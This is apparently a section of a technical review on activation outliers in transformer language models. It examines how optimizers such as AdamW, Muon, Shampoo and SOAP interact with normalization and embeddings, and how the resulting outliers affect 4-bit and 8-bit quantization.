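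*Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026) provides independent evidence that normalization and optimizer interact. It compares three kinds of normalization under two optimizers, in billion-parameter models trained for 1,000 steps. Replacing RMSNorm with Derf, which squashes each coordinate into a fixed range, raised the loss by 0.31 nats under AdamW and by 0.97 under Muon. DyT, a similar replacement, showed no such penalty. At the chosen learning rates, weights grew about twice as fast under Muon as under AdamW, which pushed 83% of Derf's outputs in a late layer to their limits, compared with 10% under AdamW. The experiment didn't measure outliers, and using Derf and DyT would complicate such a measurement because they act on each coordinate separately, which by itself gives the residual channels a special role.

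### Other proposed causes

Other explanations start from attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that sinks concentrate gradients during the backward pass and that massive activations regulate these gradients. Normalization makes this possible because its output depends only on a vector's direction. Making the vector 1,000 times longer therefore makes the gradient that passes back through the layer 1,000 times weaker. This would explain why the activations of a few tokens grow so large in Pre-Norm models, but not why they grow along an axis, because length in any direction has the same effect.

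*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that outliers let a model scale down the rest of a vector in the forward pass. For example, if one coordinate in a vector of 1,000 ones increases to 100, the vector's RMS rises to 3.3, so RMSNorm shrinks every other coordinate to 0.3. A small RMSNorm weight on the outlier channel can then shrink the outlier itself. In one model, the weight for dimension 304 dropped as low as 0.004.

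Any large component could do the rescaling, but a per-channel gain can scale that component down separately only if it lies along an axis. Per-channel gains might therefore favour axis-aligned outliers even without Adam, as the ablation by Kaul and colleagues suggests. The paper's title calls such rescaling essential for training. If that is right, the rescaling can't depend on axis-aligned outliers, since models without them reach the same loss.

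The feed-forward block is another source. Llama-style models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear readings of the same input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that for massive activations in Llama 2 7B, the block's output in an affected channel is roughly

$$\lambda\,\langle u,h\rangle^2,$$

where $h$ is the normalized input, $u$ a fixed direction and $\lambda$ a very large number. The affected channels share nearly the same $u$, so they spike together at the few tokens that point that way. He and colleagues left SwiGLU out of their largest models because it is a known source of outliers. Their runs therefore show that outliers can arise without it, but not that the OP block would suppress them in a model that has it.

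Chavan and colleagues link outliers to the largest singular values of the weights. In layer 5 of SigLIP2, a single singular component accounted for 93% of the largest activation, compared with 5% in CLIP. But these activations are in the feed-forward layers, where the nonlinearity may already favor the coordinate axes. A large singular value also doesn't show which optimizer setting made it grow.

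The most detailed study of outliers during training is *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which concerns pretraining in a 4-bit number format. It compares a model with softmax attention to one with gated linear attention, which has no softmax, and identifies three sources of outliers: softmax, the gates of linear attention, and SwiGLU. Softmax can give a token almost no weight only if the scores differ widely, and the largest score grew from 4 to 10 during training. In SwiGLU, the two weight matrices became steadily more parallel, which makes the output grow with the square of the input. The linear-attention model had fewer extreme values overall but still developed local spikes, so outliers can arise without softmax.

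Dong and colleagues compared architectures, not optimizers, so their findings are not evidence against the optimizer's role. Early in training, between about steps 400 and 5,400, the spikes drifted from channel to channel, and later they settled into a small, fixed set. This timeline is consistent with an optimizer that favors axes in general but no particular axis.

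## Outliers under Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

In their exact forms, Muon, Shampoo and SOAP are rotation-equivariant, so by the symmetry argument they should have the same advantage over Adam. In experiments, however, their results differ widely. Replacing AdamW with SOAP in OPT models cut channel kurtosis to about a tenth of its original value. Replacing Adam with Muon in a Llama-style model reduced kurtosis by only 13%, and Shampoo produced the largest outliers in a comparison of six optimizers. The models also differed in their normalization gains and in which weights were still trained with Adam, and either can break the symmetry.

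### The same step-size rule in rotated coordinates

He et al. compared two pairs of optimizers: AdamW with SOAP, and ordinary AdaFactor with AdaFactor in Shampoo's eigenbasis. The optimizers in each pair differ only in the coordinates in which they set their step sizes. The comparison builds on a finding by Vyas et al., who developed SOAP, that Shampoo can be understood as AdaFactor running in Shampoo's eigenbasis, just as SOAP runs Adam there.

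The experiments used 130-million-parameter Pre-Norm models whose normalization layers have no trainable gains. In both optimizer pairs, rotating the coordinates removed most of the outliers, and runs with other batch sizes and learning-rate schedules gave similar results. SOAP also learned faster per step than AdamW, so slow training can't explain its smaller outliers.

The eigenbasis moves the optimizer away from the residual channels, but gradients along its directions are also less correlated, so separate step sizes suit them better. On its own, SOAP's result could therefore come from better step sizes. OrthoAdam makes that explanation less likely, because its random coordinates lack this advantage and it still removed the outliers in GPT-2 models that used a single shared gain.

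SOAP's effect also depends on the attention block. In the OPT models, it reduced average kurtosis by a factor of 12 with standard attention. With gated attention, where a trainable gate can switch off a head's output, kurtosis fell only from 28.8 to 16.7. Raising AdamW's $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ gave a similar kurtosis of 16.0.

Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, had a larger effect than either. Removing it raised the gated model's kurtosis under AdamW from 4.5 to 28.8. A comparison of two optimizers is therefore hard to interpret if such settings also differ.

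### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Matrix optimizers run more slowly than Adam. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Muon and Shampoo with Adam on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Muon processed 97.9% as many tokens per second as Adam, and Shampoo processed 75.5% as many. SOAP's training program took at least three hours to compile. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) found similar slowdowns on other hardware. At 1.5 billion parameters, a training step took about 2% longer with Muon than with AdamW, and 27% longer with Shampoo.

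Park and colleagues therefore chose Muon, which also needs a third less memory than Adam because it stores one running average instead of two. They combined it with two changes to the architecture and called the recipe Outlier-Safe Pre-Training (OSP).

The first change gives each normalization layer a single trainable scale, as in the models of Kaul and colleagues. Park and colleagues first tried fixed scales, but one made early training very slow and another made training unstable later, so they made the scale trainable.

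OSP's second change is to the embeddings. It still trains the embedding matrices with Adam, because orthogonalizing their updates would have slowed training by another 6%. To keep Adam's preferred axes out of the residual stream, OSP inserts a trainable square matrix $P$ after the embedding and another before the unembedding. If $e$ is a token's embedding, the stream starts as $Pe$. Adam sets its step sizes along the coordinates of $e$, and $P$, which is initialized as an orthogonal matrix, mixes those coordinates before they reach the stream. After training, the two added matrices can be multiplied into the embedding and unembedding matrices, so the finished model has the standard structure.

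The two changes restore different premises of the symmetry argument. The single scale removes the per-channel gains. The projection compensates for training the embeddings with Adam, provided that Muon trains $P$, as the paper's rule of reserving Adam for the embedding layers implies. Rotating the stream by $Q$ then only replaces $P$ with $QP$, and if the initial $P$ is a random rotation, $P$ and $QP$ are equally probable.

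### What Muon achieves without the other changes

Park and colleagues tested the parts of the recipe on Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Scores are average percentages over ten benchmarks. For the 4-bit scores, they rounded weights, activations and the stored attention keys and values to the nearest 4-bit level. For the last column, they also applied a fixed rotation (a Hadamard transform) to the hidden activations inside the feed-forward blocks.

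| Version | Excess kurtosis | Score, 16 bits | Score, 4 bits | Score, 4 bits with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Muon, with Adam on the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 | 38.4 |
| Muon on the embeddings too | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| Muon and embedding projections | 703.23 | 40.0 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
| Muon and single-scale normalization | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
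| Muon and both changes (OSP) | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 38.9 |

Muon in its usual form, with Adam on the embeddings, left 87% of the kurtosis. Training the embeddings without Adam cut the remaining kurtosis by a factor of four, so the embeddings are one source of outliers. Per-channel gains appear to be a stronger source, since replacing them with a single scale cut kurtosis by a factor of 24. The full recipe is the only version that brought excess kurtosis close to zero, the value for an arbitrary basis, and the only one that does not obviously violate the symmetry premises.

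This agrees with the ablation by Kaul and colleagues, in which OrthoAdam also failed when each channel had its own gain. But it still conflicts with the results on the OPT models, where SOAP worked well despite per-channel gains.

The ablation doesn't include a model trained with Adam, single-scale normalization and embedding projections, so it can't show how much of the final drop is due to Muon. Elhage et al. and Kaul et al. found strong outliers in Adam-trained models with single-scale normalization, which suggests that the architectural changes alone probably wouldn't have been enough to prevent outliers, although those models had no embedding projections.

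The small difference between Adam and plain Muon is also uncertain. The paper lists a learning rate of 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon, which aren't directly comparable because the optimizers scale their steps differently. But Adam's rate is five times the default used by He and colleagues, who found that higher rates enlarge outliers. With a lower rate, Adam's kurtosis might have been no higher than Muon's.

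In plots of the 20th layer, the largest activations at the input to attention are smaller with plain Muon than with Adam (around 0.5 versus 1.5), but at the input to the feed-forward block they are larger (around 4 versus 2).

The kurtosis of a single vector can't exceed its width, which is about 2,000 channels in these models. If the figure of 1,819 were an average of per-token kurtosis, one coordinate would have to dominate almost every token. It was more likely calculated from the pooled values of many tokens, in which case a few massive activations could determine it. The ablation may therefore reflect massive activations more than outlier channels.

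### Scores in 4 bits

Park and colleagues then trained the full recipe and an Adam baseline on one trillion tokens. OSP's kurtosis stayed low throughout. (The figures of 0.04 and 1,818.56 in the paper's abstract come from the shorter runs, although they appear next to the 4-bit scores of the long ones.)

Without quantization, the Adam model scored slightly higher on average than OSP (45.9 versus 44.4). In 4 bits, the Adam model's average fell to 26.5 and OSP's to 35.7. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions where guessing gives about 25%, the Adam model fell from 59.5 to 25.7 and the OSP model from 57.5 to 45.9. Twelve openly available models of similar size scored between 26.2 and 29.3 in 4 bits, though some had been much better than OSP before quantization.

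These scores come from simple rounding. More careful methods recover most of the Adam model's losses:

| 4-bit method | Perplexity, Adam | Perplexity, OSP |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 14,475.5 | 45.9 |
| QuaRot, which rotates the model first | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| SpinQuant, which learns the rotations | 14.9 | 13.7 |

OSP remains ahead, but someone who would use SpinQuant anyway gains far less from it than the scores for simple rounding suggest.

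The shorter runs also show that kurtosis does not reliably predict how well a model quantizes. Applying Muon to the embeddings as well cut kurtosis by a factor of four, but the 4-bit score fell from 29.0 to 26.3. Plain Muon and Adam had similar kurtosis, but rotating the feed-forward activations raised Muon's score to 38.4 and left Adam's at 26.9. With that rotation, plain Muon scored within a point of the full recipe.

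Muon thus made a large difference to quantization that the kurtosis figures don't reflect. The rotation acts on the hidden units of the feed-forward block, where the nonlinearity gives the coordinate axes a special role under any optimizer. Much of the remaining difficulty in quantizing the plain Muon model apparently came from these units, whereas the Adam model also had serious problems elsewhere.

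### Massive activations in Muon-trained models

Park and colleagues also searched for individual activations more than six standard deviations from the mean. The Adam-trained model had them at delimiters and similar tokens, as in earlier studies. The OSP model had none in any component they examined, although many of its heads still directed most of their attention to the first tokens.

OSP removed massive activations while keeping the ordinary softmax, whereas Kaul and colleagues had to change both the softmax and the optimizer to remove the first token's massive activations.

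Park and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that softmax depends only on the differences between attention scores. Scores of 5 and −5 give the same attention weights as 0 and −10, so a head can ignore tokens without pushing their scores towards negative infinity. Bondarenko and colleagues had argued instead that a head can do nothing only if it gives most tokens extremely negative scores, which requires large activations.

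The measurements fit this explanation. In heads with attention sinks, the Adam model's queries and keys had a few very large channels, and most attention scores were negative. In the OSP model, the large values were spread over many channels, and the scores were more balanced. Park and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and it compares only two models.

It is harder to tell whether OSP removed the large vectors or only turned them away from the axes. Suppose that one token in 2,048 has a vector 100 times as long as the others, spread over the channels like Gaussian noise. Each token's own kurtosis is 3, but the kurtosis of all the values together is about 4,200. If Park and colleagues pooled tokens before normalization, their value of 0.04 rules out such a vector. If they pooled tokens after normalization, all vectors would be equally long, and neither the kurtosis nor the search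 for extreme values would reveal it. The Adam model's value of 1,819 is hard to obtain from normalized vectors, which suggests that they pooled before normalization, but the paper's formula doesn't settle this.

The search for extreme values covered Adam and the full recipe, but not Muon alone. The kurtosis of 1,575 under Muon alone suggests that massive activations remain, but outlier channels could also contribute to it.

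The same question applies to much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-5, which NVIDIA names as leading open models trained with Muon. If such a model has per-channel gains and its embeddings are trained with Adam, the OSP ablation gives little reason to expect small outliers. Researchers can check this directly because the weights are public, but they would need to record both the length of each token's residual vector and its largest coordinate.

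### Six optimizers compared

Vlassis and colleagues compared AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP and two other matrix optimizers, PSGD and Scion. PSGD learns one matrix for the rows and one for the columns, as Shampoo does, and Scion uses the same kind of orthogonalized update as Muon. The models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and followed the design of OLMo 2, an open language model. Vlassis and colleagues tuned each optimizer's settings on the smallest model, then tried eight learning rates for each optimizer at every model size except the largest.

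Higher learning rates raised the max-median ratio (MMR) under all six optimizers. Muon consistently had the lowest MMR and Shampoo the highest. Muon also had the best benchmark accuracy from 350 million parameters upwards, so its low MMR isn't a sign of poor training. At 1.5 billion parameters, it reached 69.2%, compared with 67.9% for AdamW.

If no coordinate were special, the MMR would stay near 5 at every learning rate. It rises even under Muon, so something in these models still favours the coordinate axes.

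Per-channel gains are one likely cause, and the parameter counts imply that the models have them. The 760-million-parameter model has 729,974,655 parameters. If its vocabulary has 32,000 entries and its feed-forward layers are four times as wide as the residual stream, its weight matrices account for all but 67,455 of these. This remainder equals 35 × 1,920 + 255, which is one gain for each of the 1,920 channels in 35 normalization layers, plus one number for each attention head. The same assumptions also reproduce the 50-million-parameter model's count exactly.

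These gains can enlarge a channel directly. OLMo 2 normalizes each block's output instead of its input, so each gain multiplies its channel just before the output is added to the residual stream.

The embeddings may be another cause. The models use a single matrix as both embedding and output head, so if Adam trains that matrix, Adam affects the residual channels at both ends of the network. Vlassis and colleagues don't say which weights are trained with Adam in each optimizer's runs.

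The optimizer named in a paper may also differ from the one actually used. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) reported in *Advancing Model Refinement* that fine-tuning with Muon makes models easier to quantize than fine-tuning with Adam. Their later correction explains that a software library had replaced both optimizers with AdamW, so the comparison provides no evidence about Muon.

### Why Shampoo has the highest ratio

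All these models have gains and shared embeddings, so those features alone can't explain why Shampoo has larger outliers than AdamW. The result is especially surprising because He and colleagues found small outliers with a close relative of Shampoo, AdaFactor run in Shampoo's eigenbasis. The choice of measure is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, since they also found that MMR and channel kurtosis rise and fall together.

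One possible reason is the version of Shampoo used. Besides the row and column matrices, the appendix by Vlassis and colleagues lists running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. The variant that takes its step length from Adam would need exactly these two averages. But that variant breaks rotation equivariance only mildly, so it would be a weak explanation on its own.

A second possibility is that Shampoo amplifies an asymmetry that comes from elsewhere. Xu distinguishes methods like Muon, which control the singular values of the current update, from methods like Shampoo, which rescale gradients using statistics of past gradients. Suppose the gradient along one direction suddenly grows to ten times its usual size. Muon without momentum would take the same size step along that direction as before, while a version of Shampoo that averages its statistics slowly would take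 a step about ten times as long.

The Shampoo and Muon update rules are both rotation-equivariant, so neither would create a preference for the axes. But if the gains or embeddings already favour a channel, Shampoo could let that channel grow faster, while Muon would limit each step. This would fit the ranking, though no experiment has isolated the effect in these models. The learning rates could also contribute, since each optimizer had its own best rate and higher rates raised the MMR for every optimizer.

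Where outliers are measured may matter most. Vlassis et al. report the MMR only at the end of the network, for the vectors that enter the output head. If they took these vectors after the final normalization layer, that layer's gains had already rescaled every channel. He et al. found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur in the last layers, and that Pre-Norm models and models with their Outlier Protected block have similar kurtosis there, even when it differs greatly in earlier layers.

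Shampoo could therefore have the highest MMR at the output and still have small outliers in the middle of the network. Measuring every layer of the same models would test this. Shampoo's larger models also withstood 4-bit rounding better than those trained with any other optimizer, so its high MMR was a poor predictor of damage from rounding.

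## Quantizing models trained with different optimizers

In experiments with 8-bit rounding, the optimizer that produced the smallest outliers usually produced the models that were easiest to quantize. In the largest comparison with 4-bit rounding, however, models trained with Muon had the smallest outliers but were among those that degraded most, while models trained with Shampoo had the largest outliers and degraded least.

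### Rounding with one scale per row

The simplest method is symmetric rounding with one scale per row. In 4 bits, it stores each number as an integer between −7 and 7. For a row $x$, it computes

$$s=\frac{\max_j|x_j|}{7},\qquad q_j=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x_j}{s}\right),\qquad \hat x_j=s\,q_j,$$

where $s$ is the step between neighbouring levels, $q_j$ the stored integer and $\hat x_j$ the value that the model recovers. For activations, a row is one token's vector. For a weight matrix, it holds the weights that lead to one output.

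Two rows that differ only in their first entry show what an outlier does:

| Original row | Step | Stored integers | Recovered row |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 1, 0.5, −0.8) | 2.86 | (7, 0, 0, 0) | (20, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1.2, 1, 0.5, −0.8) | 0.17 | (7, 6, 3, −5) | (1.2, 1.03, 0.51, −0.86) |

Quantization sets every entry in the first row to zero except the outlier, but causes only small errors in the second. Entries smaller than half a step round to zero, and half a step is 1/14 of the row's largest entry. At least half of a vector's coordinates therefore become zero if its largest coordinate is more than 14 times its median.

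In 8 bits, the integers run from −127 to 127, and the threshold drops to 1/254 of the largest entry. The first row then dequantizes to (20, 0.94, 0.47, −0.79), so an outlier that causes large errors in a row at 4 bits can have very little effect at 8 bits.

Row scales are popular because they can be moved outside the sums in a matrix product:

$$\sum_jW_{ij}x_j\approx s^W_i\,s^x\sum_jq^W_{ij}\,q^x_j.$$

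The hardware multiplies and adds small integers, then applies the two scales once at the end. A separate activation scale for each channel would deal with outlier channels directly, but it would differ between terms of the sum, so the hardware couldn't apply it at the end. With row scales, an outlier channel makes the rounding coarser in nearly every row, because it is large for nearly every token.

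### Eight bits: smaller outliers usually help

He et al. trained 125-million-parameter OPT models on about 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, then tested quantization on them. They compared the Pre-Norm block, a version with gated attention, and their Outlier Protected (OP) block, which reads from the residual stream without normalizing it. Each cell below gives the perplexity before and after rounding weights and activations to 8 bits, with the average channel kurtosis in brackets.

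| Training settings | Pre-Norm | Gated attention | OP block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, default | 16.00 → 63.4 (25.6) | 15.63 → 16.2 (4.5) | 15.64 → 16.01 (3.6) |
| No dropout | 15.53 → 105.9 (46.7) | 15.08 → 18.7 (28.8) | 15.15 → 15.78 (7.1) |
| Also a higher learning rate | 15.40 → 59.0 (61.4) | 14.99 → 17.04 (28.8) | 14.96 → 15.60 (12.0) |
| Also a larger $\epsilon$ | 15.19 → 216.2 (43.6) | 14.78 → 15.54 (16.0) | 14.89 → 15.62 (6.0) |
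| SOAP, with the usual $\epsilon$ | 14.80 → 16.43 (5.1) | 14.65 → 15.64 (16.7) | 14.71 → 14.87 (1.2) |

The SOAP models also use the higher learning rate and no dropout, so the fair comparison is with the third row. Quantizing to 8 bits raised the Pre-Norm model's perplexity from 15.40 to 59.0 with AdamW, but only from 14.80 to 16.43 with SOAP. SOAP was the only setting that made the standard block usable in 8 bits. With the OP block, SOAP reduced the increase in perplexity to 0.16.

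Across all fifteen models, the rank correlation between kurtosis and the increase in perplexity is about 0.89. Kurtosis is much less informative about smaller differences. Among the four Pre-Norm models trained with AdamW, the one with the highest kurtosis, 61.4, had the smallest increase. This is weak evidence, because the activation ranges came from random samples of data and the results varied widely between samples, with a standard deviation of 50 for the default Pre-Norm model.

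Some mismatches are too large for that explanation. Quantization raised perplexity by 2 to 4 points with gated attention (kurtosis 28.8) and by 47 points with Pre-Norm (kurtosis 25.6). It also raised perplexity more in the Pre-Norm model trained with SOAP than in the gated model with $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, although the Pre-Norm model had a third of the kurtosis. Kurtosis averaged over the residual stream leaves out many of the values that the quantizer rounds, including the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks.

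The losses are surprisingly large, given how little the example row lost in 8 bits. The likely reason is that He and colleagues estimated the ranges in advance instead of computing a new one for every token. A range shared by all tokens has to cover the largest value in any of them. With a massive activation of 2,622, like the one in LLaMA2-7B, the 8-bit step would be 20.6, and every value below 10.3 would become zero. With one scale per token, only the token with the massive activation would be rounded this coarsely.

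### Four bits: six optimizers compared

Vlassis and colleagues quantized the models whose max-median ratios (MMR) they had measured. For each model size, they compared the models at a validation loss that all the optimizers could reach. They rounded the weights and inputs of every linear layer to 4 bits, with one scale per row. The table shows average accuracy after rounding on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would give about 33%.

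| Optimizer | 50M | 125M | 350M | 500M | 760M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 40.2 | 45.2 | 49.2 | 55.2 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| Muon | 41.9 | 45.2 | 47.4 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 47.8 |
| PSGD | 42.7 | 47.4 | 50.1 | 54.0 | 52.1 | – |
| Scion | 42.4 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 52.1 | 53.7 | – |
| Shampoo | 40.8 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 55.7 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| SOAP | 43.4 | 46.4 | 49.1 | 50.9 | 46.2 | – |

Without quantization, the fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter models score between 67.9 and 69.2. Rounding therefore lowered the Muon model's score by roughly 20 points, but the AdamW and Shampoo models' scores by only about 4 to 6. Among the 760-million-parameter models, neither MMR nor kurtosis at the end of the last block correlated much with accuracy after rounding.

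The ranking of optimizers depends strongly on model size. At 50 million parameters, AdamW did worst and SOAP best. At 760 million, SOAP did worst and AdamW almost matched Shampoo. The scores of AdamW and Shampoo kept improving as the models grew, while Muon's leveled off at around 50.

Shampoo does less well on test loss than on accuracy. Its quantized models had the lowest loss at 350 million, 760 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but the highest at 125 million and at 500 million, where its accuracy was the best. Muon's 1.5-billion-parameter model was severely damaged on both measures. Its loss rose to 9.7 nats, a perplexity of about 17,000, compared with 43 for AdamW and 38 for Shampoo. The models had the same loss before quantization, equivalent to a perplexity of about 13, so even the best of them deteriorated badly.

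Comparing models at the same loss prevents a better model from looking more robust simply because it was better before quantization. But an optimizer that learns faster reaches that loss after fewer tokens, so the models may differ in how long they trained, which can affect outliers.

### How rounding errors build up

To explain these results, Vlassis and colleagues traced the quantization error through the network. Let $h_\ell=f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ be the activations after module $\ell$ of the original network, and $h^q_\ell=f^q_\ell(h^q_{\ell-1})$ those of the quantized one. The error $\Delta h_\ell=h^q_\ell-h_\ell$ arises both because the module's input already contains error and because the module applies a rounded function to that input.

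How much each cause contributes depends on which of the two one changes first. The paper therefore averages over both orders, which splits the error exactly into an inherited part $a_\ell$ and a new part $b_\ell$:

$$a_\ell=\tfrac12\Big[\big(f^q_\ell(h^q_{\ell-1})-f^q_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big)+\big(f_\ell(h^q_{\ell-1})-f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big)\Big],$$

$$b_\ell=\tfrac12\Big[\big(f^q_\ell(h^q_{\ell-1})-f_\ell(h^q_{\ell-1})\big)+\big(f^q_\ell(h_{\ell-1})-f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big)\Big].$$

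Each bracket for $a_\ell$ changes the input and keeps the function; each bracket for $b_\ell$ does the reverse. The squared error relative to the signal then has three terms:

$$R_\ell=\frac{\lVert\Delta h_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}=\underbrace{\frac{\lVert a_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}}_{A_\ell\text{, inherited}}+\underbrace{\frac{\lVert b_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}}_{B_\ell\text{, new}}+\underbrace{\frac{2\langle a_\ell,b_\ell\rangle}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}}_{C_\ell\text{, interaction}}.$$

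In the 760-million-parameter models, the inherited term made up nearly all of the error at almost every module. Most of the final error depends on how later layers change the error they receive, though the MMR may well predict how much error a layer adds.

The paper measures this with the gain, $G_\ell=A_\ell/R_{\ell-1}$. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and weight-rounding error $\varepsilon$, the inherited part is $a_\ell=\tilde W\Delta h_{\ell-1}$ with $\tilde W=W+\tfrac12\varepsilon$, so the gain is

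$$G_\ell=\frac{\lVert\tilde W\Delta h_{\ell-1}\rVert^2/\lVert\Delta h_{\ell-1}\rVert^2}{\lVert Wh_{\ell-1}\rVert^2/\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert^2}.$$

The numerator is the factor by which the layer scales the error, and the denominator is the factor by which it scales the signal. A gain below 1 means the error shrinks relative to the signal.

Muon had the highest gain in linear layers, and AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. Rounding hardly changed the largest singular value of the weights, so the differences in gain came from the direction of the accumulated error. With AdamW and Shampoo, this error pointed less towards the directions that the weights stretch most.

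A modest difference in gain can outweigh a large difference in outliers. Suppose one network adds a new error of $B=0.002$ at each module and has a gain of $G=0.9$, while another has $B=0.001$ and $G=1.05$. If the interaction term is negligible, the error after module $\ell$ is $R_\ell=G\,R_{\ell-1}+B$. After 50 modules, the error is 0.02 in the first network and 0.21 in the second.

This could also explain why Muon's disadvantage appears only in larger models, which have more layers in which errors can grow. Muon did at least as well as AdamW in models with 4 and 6 blocks, but worse in those with 11 to 25.

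Vlassis and colleagues don't explain why Muon should produce a higher gain, but its update rule suggests a reason. An orthogonal matrix stretches every direction equally, so it has a gain of 1. By contrast, a matrix that stretches the signal's direction tenfold and leaves the other 999 directions unchanged multiplies the signal's squared length by 100 and a random error's by about 1.1 on average. This cuts the relative squared error by a factor of about 90. If Muon's equalized updates also lead to weights that stretch directions more evenly, its layers would suppress less of the error.

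One limitation of the analysis is that the final error $R_L$ can be computed only by running the quantized network. $R_L$ correlates strongly with accuracy after rounding, so it helps to diagnose a failure, but it can't be used to predict one from the original model, which was the intended purpose of the MMR.

The split between new and inherited error can also hide the effect of outliers. In the row (20, 1, 0.5, −0.8), 4-bit rounding set three of the four entries to zero, but $R$ is only 0.005 because the outlier accounts for nearly all of the vector's length. If the next layer gives the first coordinate zero weight, its output is completely wrong and $R$ rises to 1. This would count as inherited error with a gain above 200, although the outlier caused it. A small $B_\ell$ is therefore weak evidence that outliers are harmless.

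### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies agree about SOAP at 125 million parameters, the one model size they share. Vlassis and colleagues also found that SOAP's model did better than AdamW's after quantization, with an accuracy of 46.4 against 45.2 and a lower loss. In their study, SOAP fell clearly behind only at 500 million parameters and above, where He and colleagues didn't test quantization. Part of the conflict may therefore come from the difference in model size.

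The number of bits is another likely reason. Rounding a Gaussian vector of about 2,000 coordinates with no outliers to 4 bits produces an error of about 2% of the vector's squared length. With 8 bits, the error is about 330 times smaller. An 8-bit model without large outliers has little error to pass on, so whether it works depends largely on outliers. With 4 bits, every layer adds a noticeable error even without outliers, so the gain matters much more.

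An experiment by Chavan and colleagues shows how much the benefit of smaller outliers depends on bits and rounding method. They fine-tuned the image encoder SigLIP2 with AdamW and a penalty on the largest singular values of selected layers. In one layer, the largest activation fell from 1,166 to 615. Accuracy on ImageNet before quantization was 85.0% with or without the penalty. They then applied three quantization methods designed for vision models:

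| Bits | RepQ-ViT | PTQ4ViT | ERQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| W4A4 | 37.4 → 41.4 | 3.4 → 3.9 | 65.6 → 73.0 |
| W5A5 | 46.0 → 78.0 | 44.4 → 62.0 | 78.5 → 81.9 |
| W8A8 | 83.0 → 83.5 | 83.4 → 84.1 | 83.8 → 84.0 |

The penalty made a difference of 32 points in one case and half a point in others. In 8 bits, all three methods handled the outliers even without the penalty. In 4 bits, the two weaker methods failed with or without it. Smaller outliers helped most between these extremes, where they determined whether the quantized model worked. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of outliers, because shrinking the largest singular values can also change the gain.

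These 8-bit results also show that quantizing to 8 bits isn't enough by itself to make a model as sensitive to outliers as the OPT models were. He and colleagues fixed the quantization ranges in advance, which probably contributed to that sensitivity, since a few massive activations can then affect every token. Vlassis and colleagues used a separate scale for each token, so massive activations only harm the tokens where they occur.

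Bit width and rounding can't fully explain the different results, because Park and colleagues also used simple 4-bit rounding and found that their Muon model held up slightly better than their Adam model. That Adam model's accuracy dropped almost to chance, while the 1.5-billion-parameter AdamW model of Vlassis and colleagues kept most of its accuracy.

Two features of the latter model could have kept its outliers small. Its learning rate was tuned separately for each optimizer, and its attention blocks normalize queries and keys, which considerably reduced outliers in the ablation by He and colleagues. If AdamW's outliers are already mild, Muon benefits little from reducing them further, and its higher gain could outweigh that benefit.

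The feed-forward blocks also differ. Vlassis and colleagues used an activation function that squares positive values, so a hidden unit five times as large as its neighbours becomes 25 times as large, which exceeds the factor of 14 at which 4-bit rounding erases the smaller value. Such outliers can occur with any optimizer, and an MMR from the residual stream doesn't reflect them. Rotating the hidden activations greatly improved the 4-bit score of the plain Muon model that Park and colleagues trained. Doing the same in the Muon models of Vlassis and colleagues would show whether hidden units also cause much of the loss there.

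The negative result is also weaker because the MMR and kurtosis figures come only from the end of the network, while rounding affects every block. The lack of correlation is good evidence against using these end-of-network measurements to predict damage, but measurements at the input of every linear layer might predict it better.

### Training with the rounding in place

Quantization-aware training (QAT) applies rounding during training so the model can adapt to it. Since a small change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. QAT methods therefore round in the forward pass but treat rounding as the identity function in the backward pass, a method called the straight-through estimator.

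Vlassis and colleagues trained their models again with QuEST, a method for training with 4-bit weights and activations. Before rounding, QuEST rotates the inputs and weights of each linear layer with a Hadamard transform. It also clips the largest values at the point that minimizes the squared rounding error. They kept the settings that had worked best for each optimizer at 16-bit precision.

The table gives the loss of accuracy relative to the same optimizer's 16-bit model, in percent, as calculated from the published accuracies. (For Muon's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the paper gives 2.11 next to relative figures for the other optimizers, but that is the difference in percentage points.)

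| Optimizer | 50M | 125M | 350M | 500M | 760M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Muon | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| PSGD | 1.7 | 2.3 | 8.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | – |
| Scion | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | – |
| Shampoo | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| SOAP | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | – |

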